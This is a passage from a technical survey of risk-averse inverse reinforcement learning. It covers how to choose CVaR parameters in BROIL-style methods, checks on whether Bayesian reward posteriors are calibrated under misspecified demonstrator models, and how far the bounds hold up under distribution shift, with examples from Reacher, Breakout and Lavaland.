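The papers on BROIL and PG-BROIL describe values of α between 0.9 and 1 as typical, and their experiments use 0.9, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.99. The Basel rules published by the Bank for International Settlements require banks to calculate expected shortfall, another name for CVaR, at the 97.5th percentile every day. For a normal distribution this is 2.34 standard deviations from the mean, almost the same as the 2.33 of the 99% VaR that it replaced, so the choice of percentile owes a good deal to continuity with the older rule. A bank can also check its tail estimates because it learns its actual profit or loss the next day, whereas an agent with an uncertain reward never observes its true return.

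The stakes are a better basis for choosing α. A hypothesis with probability p can make up at most p/(1−α) of the tail, so a disastrous misunderstanding with a probability of 1% can make up at most a fifth of the tail at α = 0.95, but all of it at α = 0.99. The designer can therefore identify the least probable misunderstanding that should be able to determine CVaR by itself, and set 1−α to its probability. That probability might be 10% for the vacuuming robot and well under 1% for the car.

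In principle, the rewards should reflect the stakes, with a crash counting for much more than a scratched floor. But fixing the norm of the weights limits how bad any hazard can be relative to everything else, so the designer has to account for the stakes partly through α and λ. This adjustment is crude because it makes the agent more cautious about every uncertain feature, not only the dangerous one.

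High stakes don't justify setting λ to zero either. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway because it considers only improbable events.

### What axioms can settle

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, try to derive a robot's risk measure from principles. They imagine a certification agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot might cause, and ask what rules a sensible deposit should follow. Four of their six axioms are the coherence properties from the first section. Under the fifth, if two costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for both must equal the sum of the separate deposits, because neither cost hedges the other. The sixth requires equal deposits for any two tasks with the same distribution of costs.

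These axioms exclude some popular measures, including the mean cost plus the variance. Suppose one controller costs 1, 2, 3 or 4 in four equally likely cases, and another costs 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four cases. The first never costs more, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, against 3.44 for the second, so a robot using this measure would choose the second. VaR fails the axioms because it can penalise hedging. Entropic risk, which PG-BROIL tried as an alternative to CVaR, fails them partly because it depends on the unit of cost.

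The mean, the worst case and CVaR at every level satisfy all six axioms. So does any weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, and a theorem that Majumdar and Pavone cite shows that no other risk measure does. BROIL's objective belongs to this family, since it puts a weight of λ on CVaR at α = 0 (the mean) and the rest on CVaR at the chosen α. The axioms therefore support the form of the objective but don't determine λ or α.

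Majumdar and Pavone suggest choosing within the family by learning a risk measure from how people judge risk in the application. But people may judge the risk of bad luck differently from the risk that a robot has learned the wrong objective. Someone who accepts a small chance of a late delivery might not accept the same chance that the robot has learned the wrong definition of a delivery.

### Asking the user

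A user's tolerance is easiest to elicit when the rewards have a unit. Suppose the amounts in the grey-region example are dollars, and the owner would pay up to $50 to keep the robot out. The blended value of entering should then be −50. At α = 0.9 this gives 5λ − 270(1−λ) = −50, so λ is 0.8. But α = 0.95 with λ = 0.89 fits the answer equally well, so one question can't determine both numbers. A second question, such as how much the owner would pay to avoid a 10% chance of losing $100, can distinguish the two pairs. The answer would be $28 with α = 0.9 and λ = 0.8, but only $20 with α = 0.95 and λ = 0.89.

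When performance has no natural unit, it is better to present policies than parameters. One can solve the problem for several values of λ and plot each policy's mean against its CVaR, as Brown and colleagues do for the factory. λ determines how much CVaR must improve to justify a loss in mean performance. At λ = 0.8, giving up one unit of mean performance is worthwhile only if CVaR improves by more than four units, while at λ = 0.3 an improvement of 0.43 is enough. A natural place to stop is a bend in the curve where further gains in CVaR start to require much larger losses in mean performance.

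For a linear program, this curve consists of straight segments, and λ can't single out a point in the middle of one. The designer can select such a point by maximising mean performance subject to CVaR being at least some level c, which adds one linear constraint to BROIL's program. Many people will also find it easier to set c, the lowest acceptable average over the worst 5%, than to choose λ.

The user needs to see CVaR and mean performance separately, not just the blended score. CVaR is a lower bound on true performance if the true reward has a posterior probability of at least 1−α, but mixing in a higher mean can raise the blended score above true performance.

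A sweep over α is also useful, because it may show that the choice hardly matters. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) reports one for planners that are uncertain about the state of the world rather than the reward. In a laser-tag task, the risk-averse planner's tail cost stayed at about 20 for every α from 0.5 to 0.99. The tail cost of a planner that minimised average cost rose from 14.6 at α = 0 to 167.1 at α = 0.99. Any cautious setting would have been adequate in that task, although at α = 0.99 only two of the planner's 200 samples were in the tail.

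### Values of λ chosen with hindsight

The published results for PG-BROIL give little help with choosing λ in advance. Javed and colleagues found the best values, 0.8 for TrashBot and 0.3 for Boxing, by scoring the trained policies on the true task. They used the trash collected and the time in the grey area for TrashBot, and the game score for Boxing. Someone deploying a robot with an uncertain reward doesn't have these true scores, and if they did, they could train on the true reward directly. The competing methods had no comparable setting tuned on the true score, so part of PG-BROIL's lead may come from the tuning.

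The values also differ a lot between tasks. PG-BROIL's robot-arm experiment used λ = 0.15. These results show that each task had a good λ, but they don't show that a designer could have found it.

Testing on rewards drawn from the posterior doesn't help in choosing λ, because λ = 1 maximises the average over those rewards and so must score highest on average. A lower λ can score higher on the true task if cautious policies happen to do well under the true reward, if the posterior is wrong, or if the blended reward is easier to optimise. Results from one task can't separate these explanations. A fairer test would be to choose λ on development tasks with known rewards, then report results on new tasks with λ fixed.

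*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) adjusts a walking robot's level of caution as it operates, using a bandit algorithm that favours whichever level has produced the highest returns so far. This works when the robot can measure its return. When the reward is uncertain, a person would have to rate the outcomes, and those ratings would probably be more useful for updating the posterior than for choosing the level of caution.

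### A procedure

1. Settle the performance measure and the reward scale before choosing α or λ, since both numbers depend on them.
2. Name the misunderstandings that would do serious harm, and decide how improbable one can be and still determine the decision alone. Set 1−α to that probability. If there is no basis for a figure, start at α = 0.95.
3. Draw enough independent samples to leave at least 50 in the tail, which means 1,000 at α = 0.95 and 5,000 at α = 0.99. If that isn't feasible, lower α openly instead of relying on a tail of two or three samples.
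4. Optimise a policy for several values of λ, including 0 and 1, and for one value of α on either side of the chosen one.
5. Score every policy on a fresh set of samples and plot the mean against CVaR.
6. Show the people who would bear the losses what each policy does and which hypotheses fill its tail. Let them pick a policy or set a floor on CVaR.
7. Fix α and λ before any test on the true task. If the test covers other values of λ as well, publish all the results and not only the best.
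8. Score the final policy on another fresh set. Report the mean, VaR and CVaR with their sampling errors, and add the bound on CVaR if the sample is large enough for it to be informative.

If neighbouring values of α lead to very different behaviour, it is useful to find the hypothesis responsible. In the grey region, it would be the 5% chance of −500. One more demonstration or comparison that tests this hypothesis will probably help more than tuning α further.

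## Checking whether the reward posterior can be trusted

All the bounds and policies so far depend on the reward posterior, which depends on a prior, a list of features and a model of how the demonstrator or rater makes choices. If any of these is wrong, the calculation still produces a number labelled "95%", and the error can't be detected from that number alone.

### What a 95% bound promises

Suppose a demonstrator with β = 1 chooses between left and right. Left is better by 1 under reward R₁ and worse by 1 under R₂, and the prior gives R₂ a probability of 4%. The policy being evaluated loses nothing under R₁ and 10 under R₂. If the demonstrator goes left, the probability of R₂ falls to 1.5% and the 95% bound on the policy's loss is 0. If the demonstrator goes right, the probability rises to 10% and the bound is 10.

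When R₁ is the true reward, the bound always holds. When R₂ is true, the demonstrator still goes left 27% of the time, and the bound of 0 is then wrong, so it holds only 73% of the time. Averaged over the prior, the bound holds 98.9% of the time, which is above the promised 95%. A frequentist guarantee is stricter because it requires the bound to hold at least 95% of the time for every possible reward, however improbable that reward is under the prior.

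The bounds in this line of work hold only on average over the prior, though the terminology can hide this. Bajgar and colleagues call a policy "probably approximately correct", which usually implies a frequentist guarantee, but their probability is over the reward posterior. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* uses the same phrase for a method that, with high probability over the random data, recovers nearly the whole set of rewards compatible with the demonstrator. This guarantee needs no prior, but it assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator and requires the number of samples to grow at least in proportion to the number of states.

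A company that sells thousands of robots might accept a guarantee that holds on average, if its prior accurately describes its customers, but a customer with unusual preferences has less reason to accept it.

### Tests that draw the truth from the prior

If an experimenter draws the true reward from the learner's prior and generates demonstrations from the learner's model of the demonstrator, an exact posterior has the right coverage, so its 90% intervals contain the true reward 90% of the time. This follows from Bayes' theorem and holds even if the prior is unrealistic and the demonstrator model does not describe human behavior. Good coverage in this test therefore shows only that the sampler and the code work.

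Reward posteriors can be overconfident. The gridworld test in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* showed that AVRIL's was, even though the experimenters had tuned AVRIL's main setting in its favour. QVIRL passed the test, but that is not evidence about human demonstrators. Neither are the grid results of Bajgar and colleagues, who draw rewards from the prior and give the learner the true β. Trinh and colleagues did recruit people, but eleven participants are far too few to check a 95% bound.

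### When the demonstrator errs more than β allows

Brown and Niekum also tested a demonstrator who doesn't fit the model, taking an optimal action with probability 80% and a random action with probability 20% at each step. Over 200 grids, bounds at α = 0.95 were highly accurate for values of β above 1 and up to 10, and tighter than the worst-case feature bound. At β = 50 they were tighter still, but often below the true loss. Brown and Niekum note that earlier work with expert demonstrations had used values of β from 25 to 500.

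Random mistakes are equally likely no matter how much they lower expected return. With four actions, one of them best, this demonstrator takes the best action 85% of the time and each of the others 5%, a ratio of 17 to 1. Under the softmax model, the ratio depends on how bad the mistake is. For a mistake that lowers expected return by 0.5, it is about 150 to 1 at β = 10 and about 70 billion to 1 at β = 50. At β = 50, a single random mistake can therefore leave the true reward with almost no posterior probability. The posterior then concentrates on rewards under which the demonstrator's mistakes hardly mattered, and under those rewards a bad policy may look nearly harmless too.

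More demonstrations don't fix this, as a simpler case shows. In it, one of two actions returns 1 more than the other, and the demonstrator picks the better one 90% of the time. The learner has to infer the gap Δ between their returns, and the softmax model fits the data when βΔ = ln 9, or about 2.2. The true loss from taking the worse action is always 1, and the table gives the 95% upper bound on that loss, using a flat prior and a normal approximation to the posterior.

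| Assumed β | Gap that fits | Bound after 100 choices | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.75 | 2.37 | 2.25 |
| 2.2 (correct) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 50 | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.047 | 0.045 |

In the last row the bound gets tighter and stays wrong by a factor of about 20. A robot that stops asking for demonstrations once the bound is below 0.1 would stop here, and any further demonstrations would seem to confirm the decision.

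The same thing happens with any wrong model. After n independent choices, the posterior odds between two rewards are roughly

$$\frac{P(R\mid D)}{P(R'\mid D)}\approx\frac{P(R)}{P(R')}\,e^{\,n(\ell(R)-\ell(R'))},$$

where ℓ(R) is the average log-probability that R gives to the demonstrator's actual choices. Even a small difference in ℓ dominates eventually. The posterior concentrates on the reward whose predictions come closest to the data, and if no reward in the model is right, that is the closest wrong one (or several, if they predict the same choices).

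Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, report that the softmax model tolerates any error in β, in the sense that the inferred reward still ranks policies correctly. They assume that the learner observes the demonstrator's entire policy and that the demonstrator follows a softmax, so a wrong β only rescales the reward. This happens in the table, where every row identifies the better action. Their result is compatible with the noisy-demonstrator result because a bound on the loss also depends on the reward's scale.

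Rescaling the reward may not be possible. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats a wrong noise level as a rescaled reward only if the rescaled weights stay within the learner's limit on their size. Brown and Niekum fix the norm of the weights, so their posterior can't compensate for a wrong β by shrinking the reward and has to change the relative rewards of the terrain types instead.

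### Discounting, dynamics and human biases

Other errors in the model can make the inferred reward rank policies wrongly. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. If the learner's discount factor or transition probabilities differ at all from the demonstrator's, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed on the distance between the inferred and true rewards. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60° between the standardised rewards. For small changes in the observed policy, no bound below 1 can be guaranteed, so a completely reversed ranking cannot be ruled out.

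Potential shaping explains the result for discounting. If the demonstrator discounts by γ₁ and the learner by γ₂, adding k(γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) to the reward doesn't change the demonstrator's behaviour for any k. Under the learner's discount factor, the added terms leave a residue of k(γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′), which rewards reaching certain states. Even if the two discount factors differ only slightly, a large enough k makes this residue outweigh the rest of the reward.

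The proof therefore needs very large potentials, 100 times the size of the residue when the discount factors are 0.90 and 0.91. A posterior over eight terrain weights with a fixed norm may contain no reward with such a large potential, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards could avoid their negative results, provided the true reward stays in the set. So Bayesian IRL with a few good features may still be robust, but the theorems show that any such robustness must come from the features and the prior, not from the demonstrations.

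*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reaches the milder conclusion that the learned reward transfers about as well as the demonstrator does. This assumes that a mistaken demonstrator still follows the softmax model exactly, for a reward close to the true one, in every environment. Both results can hold because a small error in the reward changes behaviour only a little, but very different rewards can also produce nearly the same behaviour.

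Human errors can be large. Suppose a person takes a reward of 1 now over a reward of 1.5 five steps later. If their discount factor is 0.9, the later reward is worth only 0.89 today, so the choice makes sense. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and a careful demonstrator will infer that the later reward is at most about 1.05, and each repetition of the choice will strengthen that inference. People also tend to discount hyperbolically, becoming less impatient when both rewards are far off, so no single discount factor fits them.

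*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reviews attempts to model hyperbolic discounting and attitudes to risk. It cites an empirical study by Chan and colleagues (2021), which found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. That is more encouraging than the theorems. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that a learner that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any misspecification, while the softmax model tolerates many kinds, but not a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics.

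### Missing features

Leaving out a feature amounts to using a prior that fixes its weight at zero. By Bayes' theorem, any reward with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability, whatever the data. This includes the half of all weight vectors that Bayesian REX rules out before the first comparison.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) tries to detect the problem by inferring β along with the weights. If no weights explain a demonstration, low values of β become more probable. At those values all weights predict nearly the same behaviour, so the distribution over weights stays close to the prior. The robot can then stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input. The method needs a fixed weight norm because β can't be interpreted without one.

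Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, across a laptop. The robot's features covered efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

- Asked to avoid the laptop, ten of the twelve gave demonstrations that led to the right weights and a high β.
- Asked to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which no feature records, they produced a low β and no clear preference among the weights. The robot could tell that it hadn't understood.
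- Bobu and colleagues then changed the starting position, so that some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. For a path of this kind, the robot inferred with a high β that the person cared about the laptop.

The method also raises false alarms. When people were asked to keep the cup close to the table, they lowered it gradually, but the robot's feature is best satisfied by lowering the cup to table height at once. These natural movements therefore looked noisy, although all twelve demonstrations together identified the right weights.

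A low β widens the posterior only over the features it already includes. A policy that maximises CVaR under this posterior will be cautious around tables and laptops but take no account of the person's body. In this situation, a warning that stops the robot is more useful than extra caution in planning.

In another study, twelve people physically corrected the robot as it moved. Estimating β significantly reduced regret compared with a fixed β when the correction concerned a feature missing from the robot's model, but made no significant difference when the feature was known. Participants also noticed less unintended learning when the robot estimated β. They did not rate it significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted, which makes sense, since detecting a missing feature doesn't teach the robot that feature. Bobu and colleagues expect detection to get harder as the robot's set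 of possible rewards grows, because a richer set can explain almost any single input.

### Held-out choices and deliberately wrong demonstrators

An obvious check is to set some demonstrations or comparisons aside and see how well the posterior predicts them. Choices that it gives a probability of 90% should occur about 90% of the time. This tests something that a policy's score doesn't. On Pong, behavioural cloning scored nearly as well as QVIRL, but the log-likelihood of the expert's held-out actions was −14.8 for cloning and −2.1 for QVIRL. (The comparison flatters QVIRL a little, since only its predictions average over uncertainty.)

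Held-out prediction can't separate rewards that predict the same choices. All three values of β in the two-action table fit the demonstrator's 90% exactly, so all three would pass the test, although one gives a bound 20 times too low. Similarly, a robot that thinks the demonstrator is protecting the laptop, when they are protecting the person's body, would still predict more paths of the same kind correctly. Some held-out cases should therefore put the laptop and the person on opposite sides. Fixing the scale takes different evidence, such as asking how much someone would pay to avoid a particular mistake. If the answer is close to 1, a bound of 0.05 can't be right.

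The other useful check is to simulate demonstrators who violate the learner's assumptions. One might err at random, another discount hyperbolically, and another care about a feature that the learner lacks. For each, the experimenter runs the entire method repeatedly and counts how often the true loss exceeds the bound. The experimenter should report the results separately for each kind of demonstrator, and for rewards with low prior probability, because an overall average can hide poor coverage in some cases. With 200 runs and coverage near 95%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the test will detect a large shortfall in coverage but not a small one.

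Such a simulation only covers failures that somebody thought of. Skalse and Abate point out that human data differs detectably from data simulated from the standard models, so some human demonstrations are needed as well.

### Widening the posterior

If the posterior looks too concentrated, one can temper it by raising the likelihood to a power t between 0 and 1. At t = 0.1, ten demonstrations count as one. This is sensible when demonstrations largely repeat each other but the model treats them as independent.

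Tempering doesn't change which reward fits best. In the two-action example with β = 50 and 100 choices, t = 0.1 raises the bound only from 0.055 to 0.079. Lowering β does change the best fit, and at β = 1 the bound is conservative. A low β is therefore the better protection when the demonstrator may be unreliable, although it also loosens the bound. Raising α doesn't help with a reward that the model excludes, because that reward still has zero probability.

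The demonstrator model could instead be learned from data. Brown and Niekum mention a method that estimates β from many demonstrations of differing quality, but leave open whether it would work with a few of similar quality. Learning the whole relationship between goals and behaviour is much harder. Skalse and Abate describe a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann about learning the reward and the behavioural model together from one stream of data, which shows that a learner that prefers the simplest joint explanation can always reach degenerate solutions. For example, it can conclude that the person is perfectly rational and wanted every mistake they made.

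### Sets of compatible rewards

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* also does without a likelihood. It requires only a limit ε on each demonstrator's loss relative to the best policy. A reward is feasible if every demonstrator's loss under it is within that demonstrator's limit. Each new demonstrator adds a linear constraint, so the feasible set can only shrink.

In the two-action example, the demonstrator errs 10% of the time and loses 0.1Δ on average, where Δ is the gap between the actions. If the declared limit on average loss is 0.1, the gap can be at most 1, so the worst-case loss from taking the worse action is 1, which is correct. This calculation doesn't use β, so a wrong value of β can't affect it. Once the error rate is known, observing more choices doesn't shrink the set of possible rewards, so repetition doesn't create false confidence.

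The difficulty is now choosing ε, and a limit in units of reward may be no easier to judge than β. If someone sets the limit at 0.05, the gap can be at most 0.5 and the set excludes the truth, which the paper's guarantees assume never happens. The set also still contains degenerate rewards, and without probabilities it gives a worst case but no CVaR.

The feasible set can still be more accurate than likelihood-based methods. The paper constructs datasets for which the feasible set's error is arbitrarily small, while the error of two standard estimators, one based on a softmax-like model and one on rankings, stays fixed. Because these examples are constructed and the estimators return a single reward, the result doesn't show how often a posterior would fail this way.

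The full set contains a continuum of rewards, so no practical algorithm can list them all. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* instead classifies individual rewards as compatible with the demonstrations or not. A designer could use a similar approach to complement a Bayesian bound, by calculating the policy's largest loss over rewards that are compatible with the demonstrations to within a generous tolerance ε and reporting it beside the VaR. If that loss is acceptable, errors in β hardly matter. If it is far above the VaR, the VaR is reassuring mostly because of the prior and the demonstrator model, and those need checking first.

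### The case for keeping the posterior

Defenders of the Bayesian approach can reply that a single best-fitting reward depends on the same features and usually on the same kind of demonstrator model, but hides the remaining uncertainty. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes this argument against the IRL systems already used for navigation and driving, most of which learn only one reward. Trinh and colleagues add that people struggle to tell whether a robot's policy or learned reward matches what they want, so the robot needs a way to assess itself. A posterior also makes predictions precise enough to test. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) accordingly treats calibration as a precondition for using uncertainty in language-model rewards.

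This reply is convincing when the alternative is a point estimate. It is weaker when the alternative is no number, because a team given a bound of 0.05 may stop testing when it would otherwise have continued. The posterior is most useful for comparing policies and for choosing the next question to ask a person. Its 95% confidence level should not be used to estimate how often the robot will fail until the method has proved reliable with demonstrators who break its assumptions.

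## Using the bounds where conditions differ from the data

The checks in the previous section test a reward posterior on situations much like those that produced it. But a robot often works in conditions that differ from those it learned in, a difference known as distribution shift. The term covers several kinds of change, and a lower-tail bound can reflect only some of them.

Suppose a cleaning robot learns from demonstrations in an office and then moves to a house. It may plan a route behind the furniture, where no demonstrator steered it. It may encounter a type of floor the office didn't have. Its wheels may slip on polished wood, which changes the dynamics. A feature may also stop tracking what people care about. In the office, keeping away from walls protected the plants, but in the house the plants are in the middle of the room.

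| Change | What to recompute | Can the bound register it? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy reaches states without demonstrations | The policy's feature counts | Yes, if those states differ from the demonstrated ones in a feature that the data say little about |
| New kinds of state appear | The feature counts, after checking what the features output for the new states | Only if the new states change the features in a way that the data never did |
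| The dynamics change | The feature counts, from runs in the new environment, and the best return under each sampled reward if the measure is policy loss | Partly, because a reward attached to actions hides a change in their results |
| A feature stops tracking what people care about | The posterior, with new demonstrations or comparisons | Only if another feature used to vary with it and no longer does |

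### The variance of a policy's return

For a linear reward with weights w, a policy with feature counts Φ has an expected return of w·Φ. If the posterior over w has mean m and covariance matrix Σ, the return has mean m·Φ and variance

$$\mathrm{Var}[w^\top\Phi]=\mathbb E\big[(w^\top\Phi-m^\top\Phi)^2\big]=\Phi^\top\Sigma\,\Phi.$$

The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the individual weights, and the other entries are their covariances. Data shrink Σ only along directions in which the demonstrated choices or compared trajectories differ. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves the extreme case for neural networks. If an input is zero in every training example, and the prior treats its weight as independent of the others, the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. The same argument applies to a reward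 weight whose feature never differs between the choices or trajectories being compared, because the likelihood doesn't depend on that weight.

In the next table, the data give a weight of 0.8 on reaching the goal, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The demonstrations never entered one region, so its weight still has a uniform prior on [−1, 1], with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.58. The last column treats returns as normally distributed and uses α = 0.9.

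| Route | Goal count | Region count | Mean | Standard deviation | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The long way round | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Through the unseen region | 11 | 4 | 8.8 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Past a hazard that has no feature | 11 | 0 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 6.9 |

The unseen region adds 5.3 to the variance, which is enough to make a cautious agent take the longer route around it. The hazard has no feature, so it adds nothing to the variance, and the route past it gets the highest bound of the three. A higher α would make the agent avoid the unseen region more strongly but would never make it avoid the hazard.

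If return is measured relative to a demonstrator, the difference between the policy's feature counts and the demonstrator's replaces Φ. Javed and colleagues point out that uncertainty about a feature then cancels if the policy and the demonstrator accumulate it equally. A feature absent from the demonstrations still counts in full, because the demonstrator's count is zero. The agent also takes a risk if it skips something the demonstrator did often.

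### Bounds that restate the prior

Along a direction without data, the bound depends only on the prior and α. If the prior on a weight is uniform on [−1, 1], CVaR at level α is −α per step in the region. At α = 0.9, for example, the worst 10% of values lie between −1 and −0.8, and their mean is −0.9.

If the designer instead allows only weights between 0 and 1, CVaR at α = 0.9 is +0.05. It stays positive at every α below 1, so even a very cautious agent will enter the region when no other option scores higher. The demonstrations are equally consistent with both priors, and more demonstrations outside the region won't help distinguish between them.

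A prior that looks neutral may also encode assumptions about unseen features. Suppose the weights have an L2 norm of 1, all directions are equally likely under the prior, and the data have fixed the goal's weight at 0.8. If the reward has three features, CVaR for an unseen one is −0.59. If it has 64 features and the data contain no information about the other 63, CVaR for any one of them is about −0.13, because they share the same remaining length. Adding features unrelated to the region therefore makes the agent about four times less cautious about it.

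The designer can easily check how much the data contribute to the bound by comparing the variance of the policy's return under the prior and under the posterior. If the two are close, the data have contributed little. The designer should then choose the prior for that feature deliberately, by deciding how much of the goal the robot should give up to avoid something unknown.

### States that no demonstration reached

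The clearest success under shift is a 2021 experiment with PG-BROIL, the policy-gradient method described earlier. Javed and colleagues gave the method five preferences between recordings of Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm. In these recordings, the arm never entered an uncertain region of the table, which was never near the goal. The researchers then trained and tested policies with the goal in random positions, so the region sometimes lay in the way. The reward had two features, one for being at the goal and one for being in the region.

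The table gives averages for episodes of 200 steps, over three training runs. PG-BROIL used α = 0.9 and λ = 0.15.

| Method | Steps in the uncertain region | Steps at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 11.3 | 39.9 |
| GAIL | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Most likely reward | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Posterior mean reward | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | 1.7 | 102.0 |

GAIL and RAIL also stayed out of the region, but they rarely reached the target. PG-BROIL stayed out of the region and reached the target. Its lead over the mean reward at the target is too small to mean much, given standard deviations of 60 to 70 steps, so the two differ mainly in how long they spent in the region.

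The mean reward and the most likely reward both gave the region a positive weight, although the recordings contained no evidence about it. Chance could easily explain this. The posterior had 20 samples, and the average of 20 draws from a uniform distribution on [−1, 1] has a standard error of 0.13 and is equally likely to be positive or negative. An agent that follows the mean therefore treats the region as good or bad by chance. The tail at α = 0.9 contained only two samples, but that is enough when a single weight is uncertain, because the lowest two of 20 such draws average about −0.86, close to the exact tail mean of −0.9.

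The result depends on the region having its own feature. Without one, crossing the region would not have affected any sampled reward, so nothing would have led PG-BROIL to avoid it. The test also counts avoiding the region as success, although the preferences did not indicate that it was harmful. Javed and colleagues trained the policies in the new layouts, so the experiment shows that a reward posterior can transfer to a new situation, but not that a finished policy can.

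Results were more mixed for Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock out layers of bricks. Brown and colleagues computed bounds for four partly trained policies (A to D), a policy that maximised the MAP reward, and a policy that never releases the ball. They then added one recording of each of the last two policies to the data, ranked the MAP policy's recording above all 12 original demonstrations and the other below them, and reran the inference.

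| Policy | True score | Steps | Mean before | Bound before | Mean after | Bound after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 203 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 608 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 849 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 1,021 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| MAP reward | 401.0 | 8,780 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Never releases the ball | 0 | 7,000 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

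Before the extra rankings, the best policy had by far the lowest bound, and the idle policy had a higher bound than policy A, which does play. Anyone relying on the bound would have chosen policy D and given up nine tenths of the available score.

The two errors have different causes. The best demonstration scored only 32, so the data contained no play that reached the top layers of bricks. Brown and colleagues note that the rankings couldn't rule out that only the lower bricks should be hit. The gaps between the policies' means and bounds fit this explanation. Policy D's gap is 7.7. If the MAP policy had the same mix of features per step as policy D and played 8.6 times as long, its gap would be about 66. Its actual gap is 468, so most of the extra uncertainty comes from unfamiliar features rather than length.

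The idle policy's bound has the same problem with long episodes as the Seaquest bound. Its gap per step is smaller than policy D's because the demonstrations include frames of waiting for the ball to appear. But they don't include 7,000 such frames in a row, and a method that only checks whether individual states are new would miss this.

The corrected bounds are encouraging but don't test generalisation, because they are for the same two policies whose recordings were in the data. Each new ranking directly constrains the reward weights along the direction in which the ranked policy differs from the demonstrations. A third, quite different policy might still get a misleading bound. The practical lesson is to look for policies with a high mean and a low bound, and to show a person a recording of each policy before discarding it.

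### New kinds of state

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) tested an agent in an environment containing something the designer hadn't thought of. In its gridworld, Lavaland, a designer writes a reward for maps with dirt, grass and a target. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map is 5% lava. The agent infers a posterior over the true reward from the written one, samples rewards from it, and plans for the worst of them.

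In the simplest version, the features include an indicator for lava. Since the training map has no lava, every weight on that indicator would have produced the same behaviour there, so the posterior over that weight is the same as the prior. The cautious agent therefore goes round the lava, while an agent that takes the written reward literally may drive through it. This repeats the Reacher result in a setting where the features include the thing the designer forgot.

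The harder versions remove that convenience. Each terrain type now produces 50 noisy sensor readings, and the designer has no lava indicator. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare two ways of writing the reward:

- The designer fits a linear reward to the raw readings from 1,000 examples each of dirt, grass and target. Lava produces readings unlike any of these, along directions where the posterior is still wide. The agent avoids it about as reliably as it did with the indicator.

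- The designer trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and rewards the labels. Lava must now receive one of the three labels, and some lava cells come out as target. All the methods did much worse in this version.

The classifier gives unfamiliar terrain a familiar label before the reward is computed. A lava cell labelled "target" adds to a feature count whose reward weight has little posterior uncertainty, so the variance stays small and the bound goes up. The same problem can affect any robot whose perception system sorts what it observes into a fixed list of categories.

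Worst-case planning also needs enough posterior samples. If a route crosses five new terrain types whose weights are independent and symmetric around zero, only one sampled reward in 32 makes all five bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that taking the worst sample separately at each step was substantially more robust, since it needs only one bad sample per terrain type. However, the planner then guards against a combination of rewards that no single hypothesis contains, which makes this method more conservative than a CVaR over whole returns.

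Learned features raise a further difficulty, which the work of Izmailov and colleagues helps to explain, though they studied image classifiers rather than rewards. On clean images from a standard set of photographs, a network that averaged over the full posterior was more than five percentage points more accurate than one using only the MAP weights. On pixelated versions, the averaged network got 44% right and the MAP network got 69%. In directions in which the training data do not vary, the posterior gives the network random weights from the prior, which do no harm until a corrupted image contains something along those directions. MAP training pushes the same weights to zero, so corruption along those directions does not affect the output.

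For a model that is linear in its parameters, the average prediction equals the MAP prediction, and this problem mostly disappears. A linear reward posterior therefore keeps the same mean and has a wider tail, as one would want. In a nonlinear network, the effects of random weights don't cancel. If a unit outputs max(0, wx), where x is an unseen input and w has a standard normal prior, its average output is about 0.4 times the size of x. The mean reward of something new can then be far above or below neutral for reasons unrelated to its merits.

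Bayesian REX samples only the last layer of its network, so most of its weights aren't random. The layers underneath come from ordinary training with weight decay, which shrinks any weight that the demonstrations don't use. A visual pattern that never appears in the demonstrations may therefore barely change the 64 features, and the bound will then be computed as if the new state were familiar. An ensemble of reward networks has the same weakness if every member uses weight decay. Without weight decay, the unused weights stay at their random starting values, and the spread of the ensemble reflects the initialisation.

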